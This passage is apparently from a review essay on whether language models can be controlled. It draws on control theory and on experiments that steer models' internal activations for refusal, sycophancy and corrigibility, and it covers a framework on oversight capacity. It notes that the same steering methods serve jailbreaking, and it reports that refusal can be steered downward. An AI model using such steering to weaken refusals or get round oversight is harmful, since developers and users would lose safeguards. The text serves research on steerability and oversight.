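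Even so, information decomposition is the measure most closely tied to how control fails. Redundant information survives the loss of any one source, so behaviour that depends on it should resist small interventions. Synergistic information can disappear when a single source changes, so behaviour that depends on it should be fragile. Riedl and Rosas report work that finds more synergy in the middle layers of language models and more redundancy in the early and late ones. If synergy and redundancy do affect control in this way, the same intervention should have less effect in the early and late layers and do more damage in the middle ones.

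## What control theory predicts

Control theory is the branch of engineering that studies how inputs steer a system. Unlike the measures of structure described so far, some of its results directly relate a network's wiring to how easy the network is to control. Engineers developed these results for circuits and aircraft, so the results need adapting before they apply to a language model.

### Reachable sets and Kalman's condition

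The *reachable set* from a starting state contains every outcome that inputs can produce from that state. A system is *controllable* if it can reach the same full set of outcomes from every starting state. Suppose some prompt gets a correct answer from a chatbot in a fresh conversation, but no prompt gets that answer after a user has spent an hour insisting on a falsehood. The answer is reachable from the first state but not from the second, so the chatbot is not fully controllable through prompts.

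The theory is simplest for linear systems, where

dx/dt = Ax + Bu

Here x lists the states of N nodes, A contains the strength of each link between them, u is the input, and B specifies which nodes receive it. Rudolf Kalman showed in the early 1960s that such a system is controllable exactly when the matrix

C = [B, AB, A²B, …, A^(N−1)B]

has rank N, which means that its columns point in N independent directions. B contains the directions that the input pushes directly, AB those that it reaches through one link, and so on.

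In a chain of three nodes, 1 → 2 → 3, with links of strength a and b and one input at node 1, the columns are B = (1, 0, 0), AB = (0, a, 0) and A²B = (0, 0, ab). They are independent, so the rank is 3 and the chain is controllable.

If node 1 instead feeds both of the others (1 → 2 and 1 → 3), the columns become (1, 0, 0), (0, a, b) and (0, 0, 0), so the rank is only 2 and the fork is not controllable. Nodes 2 and 3 receive the same signal in the fixed proportion a to b. If a = b, the input can raise or lower them together but cannot change the gap between them.

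Both networks have three nodes, two links and one input, so they differ in controllability only because of how the links are arranged. The fork's failure resembles spill-over, because one signal moves two nodes that the controller might want to move separately.

### How many nodes need an input

Kalman's test requires the exact strength of every link, which researchers seldom know. They can check for *structural controllability* with only a list of which links exist. A network is structurally controllable if it passes Kalman's test for some choice of non-zero link strengths, in which case it passes for almost every choice.

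Liu, Slotine and Barabási (2011) turned the question into a counting problem in *Controllability of complex networks*. Their method chooses as many links as possible so that no two share a starting node and no two share an end node. Any node that no chosen link points to is a *driver node* and needs its own input. In the chain, both links can be chosen, so only node 1 is a driver. In the fork, both links start at node 1, so only one can be chosen, and the controller must drive node 1 and one of the other two.

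They counted drivers in 37 real networks. Gene regulatory networks needed inputs at roughly 80 per cent of their nodes or more, and the nervous system of a small worm at about 17 per cent. When they rewired a network at random but kept each node's number of incoming and outgoing links, the count usually changed little, so it depends mainly on the degree distribution, meaning how many links the various nodes have. Sparse, uneven networks, in which most nodes have few links and some have very many, need the most drivers. *Diversity of structural controllability of complex networks with given degree sequence* (2019) points out that structure beyond the degree distribution can raise the number.

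The result has little bearing on transformers, even though it seems to support the view that emergent structure is an obstacle to control. Networks that grew without a plan typically have sparse, uneven wiring, but transformer layers are dense. An MLP neuron typically reads from and writes to every dimension of the residual stream, so it has thousands of links. In the random networks that Liu and colleagues analysed, the share of driver nodes falls roughly as e^(−k/2), where k is the average number of links per node. This gives 0.7 per cent for 10 links and 0.005 per cent for 20.

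Menichetti, Dall'Asta and Bianconi (2014), in *Network Controllability Is Determined by the Density of Low In-Degree and Out-Degree*, showed that a large random network needs almost no drivers if every node has at least three incoming and three outgoing links, even if some nodes have far more links than others. So the hubs that Deng and Jin found in Gemma are not evidence that the model is hard to control in this sense, and in any case their graph recorded joint activity rather than wiring.

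### The price of control

A system can pass Kalman's test and still be almost impossible to move in some directions. The *controllability Gramian*, a matrix W computed from A and B, measures the effort required. Li and Liu (2020), in *Controlling network dynamics*, give the least energy that shifts the final state by d from where it would otherwise have ended up:

E = ½ dᵀW⁻¹d

Energy here means half the squared size of the input, added up over time. Moving the state takes the least energy along the eigenvector of W with the largest eigenvalue, and the most along the one with the smallest. *Controllability Allocation Scores for Targeted Network Intervention* (2025) describes this geometrically, as an ellipsoid containing every state that one unit of energy can reach.

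An invented example shows how large the difference can be. One signal drives two nodes equally, and their states decay at rates of 1 and 1.1. The slight difference in rates is enough to pass Kalman's test. With unlimited time, each entry of W is 1 divided by the sum of the two relevant decay rates:

W = [0.500, 0.476; 0.476, 0.455]

Moving both nodes by one unit takes 2.1 units of energy, but moving the first by one unit while leaving the second in place takes 441, or 210 times as much. Warmth and agreement in a language model might likewise be easy to change together but hard to change separately, and a yes-or-no test of controllability would still class the model as controllable.

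An internal state matters only if it affects the output, which the controllability Gramian does not measure. *Empirical Minimal-Realisation Compression of Deep Neural Networks via Controllability-Observability Tests* (2026) points out that data can strongly excite a direction that hardly changes the network's output. Engineers therefore pair the controllability Gramian with an observability Gramian, which measures how strongly each state affects the output. *From Black-Box to White-Box* (2025) defines both for a neural network by treating it as linear near one input, so the values describe the network's response to small changes in that input and may differ for another.

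### Transformers as nearly linear systems

Transformers are not linear, and researchers can intervene on them far more freely than on a gene network. Someone with access to the activations can add any vector to the residual stream at any layer. B is then the identity matrix, which has full rank, so under the linear theory the model is controllable whatever A is, even if its weights are random. It is therefore more useful to ask which outputs someone can reach with a small intervention and few side effects than whether they can reach a given internal state.

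To calculate the size of the push, researchers need a model of how the later layers transform it. Nettasinghe and Joseph (2026), in *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge*, built one for GPT-2, a family of small language models from 2019. They treated the layers as steps in time and the last token's residual-stream vector as the state. For a given prompt, they held the other tokens fixed, measured how small changes in that vector pass from layer to layer, and compressed the result into a linear model with only 32 dimensions. This *surrogate* predicts the *gain* at each layer, which is the change in a concept's final score per unit of push at that layer.

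They then made the pushes in the real network, on prompts not used to build the small surrogate model. Across ten tasks, including sentiment, toxicity and irony, the rank correlation between predicted and measured gains averaged about 0.77 for the smallest network, 0.81 for the middle one and 0.995 for the largest. If this pattern holds more widely, the effects of interventions become easier to predict as models grow, which improves one part of steerability.

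However, three models from one family are weak evidence for a trend, and Nettasinghe and Joseph do not claim to know its cause. Wider networks might respond more regularly for reasons unrelated to what they learned. Repeating the measurement on untrained networks of the same three sizes would help separate the effect of size from the effect of training.

The surrogate can also be used to plan an intervention. If h lists the gains at each layer, the smallest set of pushes that shifts the score by Δy is

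u = (Δy / ‖h‖²) × h

Each layer gets a push in proportion to its gain. Suppose three layers have gains of 0, 1 and 3 and the target shift is 10. The best pushes are then 0, 1 and 3. Their energy, which Nettasinghe and Joseph measure as the sum of the squared pushes, is 10. Equal pushes at every layer would take 18.75, and a push at the middle layer alone would take 100. In the largest GPT-2 model, equal pushes often took two to five times as much energy as the planned ones, and pushing only at the last layer often took about ten times as much.

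Energy is an imperfect proxy for side effects. In the simple picture of overlapping directions, a smaller push causes less spill-over, but these experiments measured one concept's score at a time, so they don't show whether the lower-energy interventions left other behaviour unchanged. The surrogate is also valid only near the model's normal activations. The tests used pushes of length 0.5 or less, and visibly changing what a model writes usually takes much larger ones.

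Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, found a related regularity in models of several families and sizes. Within one layer, the best linear approximation is similar for different texts, so a single approximation per layer can serve many prompts. They used it to build a *feedback* controller, which checks the activations as the model runs and adjusts the push:

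push at layer k = (target strength − current strength) × K_k v_k

The vector v_k is the concept's direction at that layer. The matrix K_k accounts for how later layers will transform the push, and balances the remaining error against the size of the intervention. Skifstad and colleagues report better control over toxicity, truthfulness and refusal than earlier steering methods achieved. The method also works for jailbreaking, which means getting a model to comply with requests its developers trained it to refuse, so easier control helps attackers as well as developers.

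Feedback theory also offers an explanation of resistance that doesn't involve emergent structure. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2025) showed that common steering methods amount to proportional control, where the correction is a fixed multiple of the current error. A driver who presses the accelerator in proportion to how far the car is below its target speed will settle below that speed on a hill, because at the target speed the driver wouldn't press the pedal at all. Similarly, if the layers keep disturbing the activations in one direction, a proportional method leaves a permanent error. Adding a term that accumulates past errors removes the permanent error but tends to cause overshoot. A third term that responds to the error's rate of change reduces the overshoot.

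In their tests, proportional steering left such an error in both Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model, and a randomly initialised network with 150 layers. A network that has learned nothing can therefore show what looks like resistance, so steering that falls short is weak evidence of learned structure until researchers have tried a better controller.

### Prompts as inputs

Prompts are more restricted inputs because they can change the activations only through tokens, so which states they can reach is less obvious. In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) treat the text so far as the system's state and the tokens a user adds as its input. They define controllability statistically because nobody can check every output from every starting text. A model is *k-ε controllable* on a set of pairs of starting texts and desired outputs if, for at least a fraction 1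 − ε of the pairs, some prompt of at most k tokens produces the desired output.

"What's the Magic Word? A Control Theory of LLM Prompting" (2023) describes a search for prompts of up to 10 tokens that, placed before a Wikipedia passage of 8 to 32 tokens, would make a chosen token the model's most likely continuation. In Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b, the search succeeded over 97 per cent of the time when the target was the token that actually came next in the passage. It succeeded at least 85 per cent of the time for the 75 tokens that were most likely without the added prompt. When targets were drawn evenly from the whole range of likelihoods, it succeeded 46 per cent of the time in Falcon-7b, including for some of the least likely tokens.

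These are lower limits, since the search can miss prompts that would work. They also concern only one output token, which is much easier to control than a paragraph. An optimisation algorithm found the successful prompts, which may not resemble instructions a developer would write. A model may therefore be highly controllable in this sense even if ordinary instructions steer it poorly.

Bhargava and colleagues also proved a limit on how much a prompt can control the output of a single attention head. That output combines contributions from the fixed text and the prompt. If the part of the fixed text's contribution that points away from the desired output is longer than k × γ, no prompt of k tokens can cancel it. γ grows with how strongly the head's weight matrices can stretch a vector, which is part of the spectrum that researchers already use to summarise trained networks. Other things being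 equal, training that increases this stretching would loosen the limit, so the theorem would rule out fewer outputs, though it would not show that a prompt exists for the rest.

Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023) reached the stronger conclusion in *Taming AI Bots* that a well-trained chatbot is controllable within the space of meanings. They count text as meaningful if someone could have assembled it from pieces found on the internet, and treat sentences as equivalent if the model assigns them the same meaning. They define a chatbot as controllable only if a user can get it to a desired meaning with near certainty, because random sampling gives nearly any text a tiny chance of appearing.

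Soatto and colleagues prove a necessary condition and a sufficient condition for controlling the last few tokens. The necessary condition is that every next token can be obtained by changing only the earlier part of the text. The sufficient condition is that the model maps the choices of one particular earlier token one-to-one onto the possible next tokens. Real models break the sufficient condition at the level of tokens. If a text ends with "The capital of France is", most changes to a single word before that phrase leave the next word the same. Soatto and colleagues postulate that a one-to-one relation effectively holds between meanings instead, and their conclusion depends on that postulate.

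*On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (2025) shows how the architecture alone can make some outputs unreachable. Transformers normalise the vectors that enter each block, so each block can add only a bounded amount to the residual stream. If the network feeds an output vector straight back in as its next input, the next output must lie within a fixed distance of it, whatever the prompt. This limit holds for any weights, so it doesn't depend on emergent structure. The result doesn't transfer directly to chatbots, which convert each vector into a token before continuing.

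### Emergence and control as separate thresholds

None of this work treats emergence itself as a variable. Li and Lu (2026), in *A Bifurcation-Theoretic Framework for the Controllability of Emergent Intelligent Systems*, do so, and argue that emergence and controllability have separate thresholds. Each threshold is a *bifurcation*, a point where a small change in a parameter alters which stable states a system has. They begin with three equations:

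Ψ = c × S

dS/dt = F(S; c) − S

dc/dt = G(c, S)

S is the system's capability, from 0 to 1, and c is the probability that a "gate" (outside oversight that can block the system) works when needed. Their product, Ψ, is how much capability people can safely deploy. F describes how existing capability helps produce more, and G describes how oversight strengthens or decays.

Li and Lu assume that F is zero when S is zero and that each further increase in S adds less to F than the one before. Whether capability persists then depends on Γ, the slope of F at zero. Capability falls to zero if Γ is 1 or less and settles at a single positive level if Γ is greater than 1. They call the second outcome emergence. With F(S) = 1 − e^(−ΓS), one of the forms they use, capability goes to zero when Γ is 0.5 and to about 0.80 when Γ is 2.

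Li and Lu measure the variety of the system's behaviour as log₂(1 + MS) bits, where M is the range of tasks it may perform. Overseers must be able to distinguish at least that much variety. Their capacity to do so grows with investment and decays as staff leave and standards drift. Li and Lu also assume that this capacity erodes faster once it falls below what the system requires.

Suppose, using invented figures, that controlling the system requires 10 bits of capacity, and that capacity decays by 10 per cent a year, or 20 per cent once it falls below that requirement. Investment that adds 1.25 bits a year keeps capacity at 12.5 bits. If a crisis pushes capacity below 10, however, the same investment lets it sink to 6.25, and recovery takes more than 2 bits a year. Control is then much easier to lose than to regain, but only because decay is assumed to speed up after a shortfall. If decay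 stayed at 10 per cent, capacity would climb back to 12.5.

Li and Lu conclude that greater capability does not bring greater controllability, which follows from their equations. Their further claim that the two thresholds have no quantity in common is too strong, because the oversight requirement contains S, so capability affects both thresholds. With M at one million, raising S from 0.001 to 1 doubles the requirement from about 10 bits to 20. Their limit on required oversight depends only on the range of tasks because they set capability to its maximum. Their appendix also reports that measured audit effort grows as a power law with the scope of the work, whereas the theory predicts logarithmic growth.

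Li and Lu also state that they use "controllability" to mean permission, the power to allow or deny, rather than the power to push a system into a chosen state. An organisation could reliably switch off a model that it can't steer at all. S also doesn't describe anything inside a network, such as specialised components or overlapping directions.

The evidence so far is slight. The main figure shows the oversight measure getting worse as a toy model's capacity grows, and is captioned "Conceptual, not empirical". Li and Lu acknowledge that nobody has verified their claims on a real system, or measured a deployed system that has passed the emergence threshold while its oversight fails. Their most concrete data concern human reviewers. In two trials of journal peer review, a single reviewer caught about 21 to 30 per cent of errors, so 8 to 13 independent reviewers would be needed to miss at most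 5 per cent. Code changes in four large open-source projects had about 1.3 reviewers on average. These figures are a good reason to worry about oversight, but they have no bearing on whether a model's internal structure resists correction.

### What is left for experiments

Control theory can establish what is possible, and its results mostly suggest that language models can be controlled. Someone who can edit the activations can put the residual stream in any state, and short prompts can make a model output a surprisingly wide range of single tokens. The theory also identifies quantities worth measuring, such as the gain at each layer and how much more intervention is needed to change one behaviour while leaving another unchanged.

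Control theory alone can't predict whether training makes these quantities better or worse, because that depends on the particular weights, and different kinds of structure could have opposite effects. A useful experiment would compare the energy needed to change warmth alone with the energy needed to change warmth and agreement together, across forked training runs with different internal organisation. If the ratio of the first to the second rose with structure, that would be direct evidence that structure makes selective control harder.

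Most of these control models also assume fixed weights, so they cannot predict whether a fine-tuned language model will revert, though a separate theorem about the "elasticity" of fine-tuned models addresses this. Calculating the smallest sufficient push also leaves out damage to abilities that the equations omit, so researchers have to look for fragility in the language model's behaviour.

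## Experiments that steer a model's internal activations

If a model represents a behaviour along a single direction, adding that direction to its activations should change the behaviour. This method, called activation steering, is therefore a fairly direct test of whether developers can use emergent structure to control a model. It works to some degree in most models, but studies have found different results on whether it is less effective in larger models, partly because few of them compare models at equal steering strength.

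### Contrastive activation addition

Most of these experiments use *contrastive activation addition* (CAA), which Nina Rimsky and colleagues developed on Llama 2 models. It has five steps:

1. The researcher collects pairs of texts that contain the same question and end in opposite answers. In one pair, a user asks for help stealing money. One answer declines and the other offers tips.
2. The model processes both texts. The researcher records the residual stream at the answer, which gives h⁺ for the behaviour and h⁻ for its opposite.
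3. The researcher averages the differences over all N pairs: v = (1/N) × sum of (h⁺ − h⁻).
4. While the model answers new questions, software adds αv to the residual stream at one chosen layer. A negative α pushes away from the behaviour.
5. The researcher measures how much more likely the matching answer has become, and how the model's scores on unrelated tests have changed.

Both texts in a pair contain the same question, so subtracting one text's activations from the other's removes most of the information about the question's topic. Averaging over many pairs then reduces the influence of quirks in individual answers.

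Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, used CAA on four chat models with 7 to 8 billion weights to steer seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown). For each behaviour, Raj chose a layer, then picked the strength between −2 and 2 that had the largest effect while keeping losses on three ability tests within a fixed limit. Raj then tested the same settings on new questions. The probability of the answer Raj was steering towards rose by 0.124 on average, almost exactly as much as on the questions used to choose the settings.

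Raj also tried random vectors of the same length as the steering vector, random vectors scaled to disturb the model's answers to unrelated questions as much as the steering vector did, and vectors built from pairs with shuffled labels. None of them had much effect on average. The vector's direction therefore matters as well as its size, which is good evidence that steering relies on something the model has learned.

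Loss of ability limited the method more than resistance to steering did. When ability scores were allowed to fall by at most 1 percentage point, Raj found no usable steering strength for 32 of the 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction, and only 9 of the other 24 stayed within that limit on new test questions. With a limit of 3 points, 55 combinations had a usable strength, and 40 of them kept both their effect and their ability scores. Raj acknowledges that sampling error makes the strictest limit look harder to meet than it is.

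The settings chosen under the 3-point budget also damaged abilities that the budget did not cover. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by 6.6 per cent on average. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by 10.2 percentage points on average, though the drop was statistically clear in only 14 of the 56 cases.

### Steerability over the course of training

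The most direct evidence that structure can help control comes from following one model as it trains. *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (She, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined checkpoints taken every 15,000 training steps from CrystalCoder, an open model with about 7 billion weights. Base models seldom answer a message sensibly. In one example, the model responded to an insult by announcing a band's new album. The study therefore gave every checkpoint the same brief fine-tuning on conversations before steering it.

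They steered towards six emotions: anger, fear, happiness, sadness, surprise and disgust. ChatGPT wrote short scenarios, such as a compliment from a friend or a stranger jumping the queue, and the researchers recorded the activations at the last token of each. In a slight variation on CAA, they took the first principal component of the differences between paired activations, the direction along which the differences vary most, instead of their average. They also added it to ten upper layers instead of one. ChatGPT then rated the emotion in each answer on a scale where 10 stood for the steered answer of the fully trained chat model.

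Steering towards anger had no noticeable effect until about 68 per cent of the way through training, after which the effect grew sharply. Prompts could make the model express anger before then, so the ability to express an emotion did not guarantee that steering towards it would work. Fear also became steerable fairly early. Steering towards surprise, disgust and sadness began to work later and had weaker effects, and the results were still inconclusive at the end of training.

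The emotions also became easier to separate inside the model during training. The researchers took the dot product of an emotion's direction with the activations from new scenarios to score how well the direction captured the emotion. For anger, the scores looked like noise in every layer before 48 per cent of training but exceeded 0.8 in the upper layers after 68 per cent. The first principal component accounted for a growing share of the variation as training went on, so a single direction described each concept better.

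Four multiple-choice tests showed a similar pattern. Here the direction came from the difference between activations on correct and incorrect answers. Adding it early in training made the model less accurate, and adding it late made the model more accurate. The switch came close to the checkpoint where the separability score jumped most from one layer to the next:

| Test | Largest jump between layers (share of training) | Steering starts to help (share of training) |
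|---|---|---|
| OBQA (science facts) | 63% | 65% |
| RACE (reading comprehension) | 93% | 90% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science questions) | 99% | 99% |
| ARC-Easy (easier science questions) | 100% | 98% |

Separability and steerability could both simply rise with training, as Xiao and colleagues' emergence score and benchmark accuracy did. But the timing differed between concepts, which makes this less likely because all the concepts share the same model, size and training data. Emotions that became steerable earlier also tended to show an earlier abrupt change in their direction. However, three of the four tests switched in the last tenth of training, so there are few distinct dates to compare.

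The separability score and the steering effect may be related simply because the researchers used the same vector to measure both. If their scenarios gave a noisy estimate of the concept's direction at early checkpoints, both would be low even if the model already represented the concept cleanly. The study also covered only two models, both with about 7 billion weights. In the second, Amber, the separability scores for emotions followed a similar course.

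### Larger models

Ali and colleagues reached a less encouraging conclusion about scale. In *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, Ali, Xu and colleagues (2024) used CAA to steer refusal in Llama 2 chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights, one layer at a time. The largest effect they could get shrank as the models grew. They fitted the formula

y = 0.081 + 2.4 × e^(−0.42x)

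where y is the peak effect and x is the number of weights in billions. For the three models, it gives 0.21, 0.09 and 0.08.

Nearly all the decline comes between 7 and 13 billion weights, and making the model five times larger than that changes almost nothing. The formula also has three adjustable constants and only three points to fit, so a close fit is no evidence that the decline is exponential.

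Ali and colleagues suggest that the vector has less effect in larger models because more computation follows it. Later layers may also counteract steering, which researchers have tested separately. But this experiment covered only one behaviour, and it did not try a range of steering strengths or measure the models' ability. Steering away from refusal worked better than steering towards it at every model size. Ali and colleagues suspect that safety training had already brought the models close to maximum refusal, in which case a weak effect from steering towards refusal would not show that the models resist steering.

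In *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025) steered Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion weights at strengths from −10 to 10, for behaviours such as honesty and power-seeking. On average, positive steering produced more of the intended answers at strengths up to about 2 in the smaller model and about 6 in the larger one. Beyond those strengths the effect reversed, as the models' output began to break down. When these results are plotted against strength, both models' curves reach the same peak, and the larger model's curve looks like the smaller one's stretched along the strength axis.

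A large model can seem resistant to steering when its response curve is only stretched toward higher steering strengths. Suppose a small model responds most at strength 1 and a large one at strength 3. A researcher who tests both at 1 will see a weaker effect in the large model, even though tripling the strength for that model would remove the difference. The researcher will also see less damage in the large model and may call it more robust. Both findings could occur because a coefficient of 1 perturbs the large model less.

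Only some of Hao and colleagues' results fit this account. Their 70-billion-parameter model kept writing coherently at steering strengths that spoiled the smaller model's answers. But at strength 2, with vectors built from 89 examples, the MMLU score rose by 3.7 per cent in the smaller model and fell by 8.4 per cent in the larger one. They used only MMLU's small development set, so part of this gap may be noise, but the gap still counts against their conclusion that larger models withstand steering better.

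### Relative strength

The blocks of a transformer normalise the residual stream before they process it, so they respond to the direction of the activations more than to their length. A push of a given length turns long activations less than short ones. Raj therefore measures the *relative strength* of an intervention:

η = |α| × m / r

where m is the length of the steering vector and r is the average length of the unsteered activations at the same layer.

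In a hypothetical example, two models are steered with α = 1 and a steering vector of length 10. The activations have length 50 in the first model and 150 in the second, so η is 0.2 in the first and 0.067 in the second. If the vector is at right angles to the activations, it turns them by arctan η, which is about 11 degrees in the first model and less than 4 in the second. The second model needs α = 3 for the same turn as the first. If both models respond to the turn in the same way, the second model's curve will be the first one's stretched threefold along the α axis.

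CAA corrects for some of this because the vector comes from the model's own activations. If all the activations in the second model are three times as long, the differences between paired activations will also be three times as long, and η will stay at 0.2. A fixed coefficient is misleading only if those differences make up a smaller share of the activations in one model than in the other. Neither Ali and colleagues nor Hao and colleagues report this share. Unequal relative strength could explain both results, but nobody has shown that it does, and Raj's four models are too similar in size to settle whether it does.

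Two other findings make the explanation more plausible. In Raj's experiments, the rise in prediction error on ordinary text had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the relative strength η, so relative strength is closely related to at least one kind of damage. In experiments by She and colleagues, the most effective coefficient was about 10 for the Crystal models and about 3 for Amber, although both have about 7 billion weights. Coefficients can therefore differ about threefold between models of the same size, as much as they did between Hao and colleagues' two models.

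Checkpoint studies have the same problem, because the typical length of the activations changes considerably during pre-training. She and colleagues used a coefficient of 40 at every checkpoint in their main experiments. A principal component has a fixed length, so their method lacks CAA's automatic correction. If activations were shorter early in training, the same push would have been relatively stronger and could have broken the output, which would be consistent with the early loss of accuracy on the multiple-choice tests. If activations were longer, the push may have been too weak to have a noticeable effect. In either case, the test could have missed a usable direction.

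*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by setting the steering strength as a fraction of the average activation length at each checkpoint. The study tested steering vectors for four character traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) at 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, another open model. Steering began to work about 0.22 per cent of the way through pre-training, rather than two-thirds of the way through. The traits still developed at different times. Steering towards evil reached its full effect by about 12 billion tokens, while steering towards humour barely worked even at the end. A second model, Apertus-8B, gave similar results.

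The earlier date can't be attributed to relative strength alone, because the two studies also used different models and concepts. Moskvoretskii and colleagues discarded incoherent or out-of-character text before averaging, which probably gave them cleaner vectors from early checkpoints. They also found that a checkpoint could be highly steerable towards a trait that it seldom expressed when prompted, whereas in She and colleagues' study expression came before steerability. Steerability does seem to emerge at different times for different concepts, but its late appearance in CrystalCoder may be due in large part to the method.

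The directions also lasted through training. Vectors from the earliest usable checkpoints had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pre-training, but early vectors could still steer the finished chat model. Unrelated directions would overlap far less, so training refined these directions rather than replacing them.

### How the effects grow with strength

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) derives how the effects of steering should change with α in a simplified language model. Each concept is a set of tokens, each context contains tokens from one concept, and the trained model matches the probabilities in the data perfectly.

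In this model, the probability of the target concept rises along an S-shaped curve as steering strength increases. Most individual tokens instead become more likely up to some strength and then less likely, because a few tokens come to dominate the output. The strength at which a token peaks depends on the prompt, so no single strength is best for every prompt. The S-shape is another reason to distrust comparisons at one strength, since a model can barely respond at that strength and respond strongly at twice it.

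When the steering strength α is small, prediction error grows with the square of α, because a trained model sits at the lowest point of its error curve, where the slope is zero. The effect on behaviour is roughly proportional to α over the same range, so halving a small α roughly halves the benefit but cuts the added error to about a quarter.

By this account, any well-trained predictor gets worse when someone moves its activations away from where training left them, so some damage is unavoidable and needn't mean that the model's internal organisation is fragile. The result also suggests that some of Raj's failures under the 1-point budget came from testing push strengths in steps that were too coarse. The smallest push Raj tried was 0.5, and a weaker one might have had a useful effect without doing too much damage.

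Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested the predictions on eleven language models. The error was U-shaped around zero steering strength in all of them, and the concept curves were mostly S-shaped. At very large strengths, normalisation makes the output depend only on the steering vector, not on the prompt. Models steered this strongly towards joy gave high probabilities to tokens such as "ecstatic" and "laughter".

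### Differences between inputs

Steering vectors can work on average but fail in many individual cases. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) built steering vectors from several types of prompt. All the vectors raised the intended answer's score on average, but they shifted 29 to 43 per cent of individual cases in the opposite direction. For the six least steerable behaviours, about half the cases moved the wrong way.

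Steering worked better for behaviours where the differences between paired activations pointed in similar directions. A short calculation shows why this agreement matters. Suppose that all N differences have length 1 and that any two of them have an average cosine of c. The squared length of their average, which is the steering vector, is

c + (1 − c)/N

With many pairs this approaches c, and the average cosine between a single difference and the steering vector approaches √c. A typical example has a cosine of 0.5 with the vector if c is 0.25, but only 0.2 if c is 0.04, in which case many examples may not line up with the vector at all.

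Collecting more pairs shrinks the second term but not the first. This fits Hao and colleagues' finding that extra examples stopped helping at around 80 to 100. It also fits *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), which reports that vectors for more steerable behaviours stabilise with fewer examples.

Low agreement could come from the fractured representations that Kumar and colleagues describe, where a network handles the same concept differently in different contexts. It could equally come from a dataset that puts several behaviours under one label. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) found that simple measures of the separation between positive and negative activations correlate with steerability across model families, even after controlling for major confounders. It also cites earlier work by Daniel Tan and colleagues,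 in which properties of the dataset often explained steerability better than the model did. Much of the apparent resistance to steering may therefore come from poorly defined target behaviours rather than from the model.

Steering also works less reliably on text that differs from the examples used to build the vector. Hao and colleagues tested their vectors on 540 questions written to resemble users' requests and saw no clear effect in either model. In Raj's tests, however, vectors built from questions about language research moved answers about politics in the intended direction in most cases, and vectors built from questions about politics did the same for answers about language research. Among the cases with a clear effect on the original topic, the median retained 46.5 per cent of that effect on the new topic.

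Free-form answers were harder to control than multiple-choice ones. An AI judge scored them from 0 to 4 for the target behaviour. Sycophancy changed as intended, averaging 1.35 with negative steering, 2.29 with none and 2.77 with positive steering. Negative steering reduced refusal from 2.62 to 2.25, but positive steering also reduced it slightly, to 2.51. Hallucination rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 whether Raj used positive or negative steering. Under some settings, one of the four models often failed to finish its answer, a problem that a multiple-choice test can't reveal.

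### Side effects on other behaviours

Overlap between steering vectors explained little of the spill-over between behaviours in Raj's experiment. Raj added one behaviour's vector at a relative strength of 0.2 and measured the change in a different behaviour, repeating this for 1,176 measurements. The cosine between the two behaviours' vectors predicted the signed change only weakly, with a rank correlation of 0.29. Ignoring signs, the amount of overlap had almost no relation to the size of the change, with a correlation of 0.04.

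*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affected the others in three open models. Side effects were widespread and often asymmetric. For example, steering towards behaviour A could increase B even when steering towards B reduced A. The cosine between two steering vectors is the same in either order, so it cannot explain this asymmetry.

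How later layers respond to each vector seems to matter more than the angle between the vectors. A developer who removes the part of a warmth vector that overlaps with an agreement vector may therefore still change how much the model agrees. Superposition may contribute to this spill-over, but these measurements don't support using the cosine of the angle as a reliable estimate of how large the spill-over will be.

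### Broad and detailed targets

How easily a behaviour can be steered also depends on how precisely the developer specifies it. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SteerEval, a benchmark that covers personality, sentiment and language features, with targets at three levels of detail. A first-level target states what to express, such as autonomy. The second level adds how to express it, for example by presenting decisions as self-made. The third requires particular wording, such as including "self-authored". A language model scores each answer from 0 to 4 for expressing the concept, for following the user's instruction and for fluency. The benchmark combines the three scores with a harmonic mean, which is low if any of them is low.

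In Gemma-2-9B, steering with the average difference between activations, as in CAA, scored 2.76 at the first level and 0.07 at the third. The score for RePS, which trains the vector on pairs of matching and non-matching answers, fell from 2.94 to 1.72. Prompting scored about 3 at every level. Trends were similar in Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. For detailed targets, stronger steering often left the concept score low even when it damaged the rest of the answer.

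Prompts got the models to produce the required words, so the failure lies in the intervention. Producing a particular phrase takes strong steering at a few tokens and little elsewhere, and Heyman and Vandeputte found that popular steering methods lack this kind of variation.

Prompting also did well when researchers counted side effects. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on two models. Any activation method that had a stronger effect than prompting also caused greater side effects overall. Methods that learned their interventions from data tended to do better than those that did not.

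### Separating structure from size

Studies disagree about whether larger models are easier or harder to steer. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) examined Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion weights. The number of steerable concepts rose from 5 of 23 in the smallest model to 9 of 23 at 2.8 billion weights, then stayed level. The average effect of steering grew about 3.4 times. The study counted a concept as steerable if its linear representation in the model was accessible enough, so the count describes structure more than control. But accessibility had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the actual effect of steering.

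The background literature is also inconsistent on whether larger models are easier to steer. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) cites a report that newer or larger models can be more steerable, while *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) cites work in which larger models are not necessarily more steerable. This disagreement would make sense if size matters mainly through other things that vary with it, such as depth, ability or the model's baseline behavior after safety training. Comparing models of different sizes therefore doesn't isolate the effect of structure.

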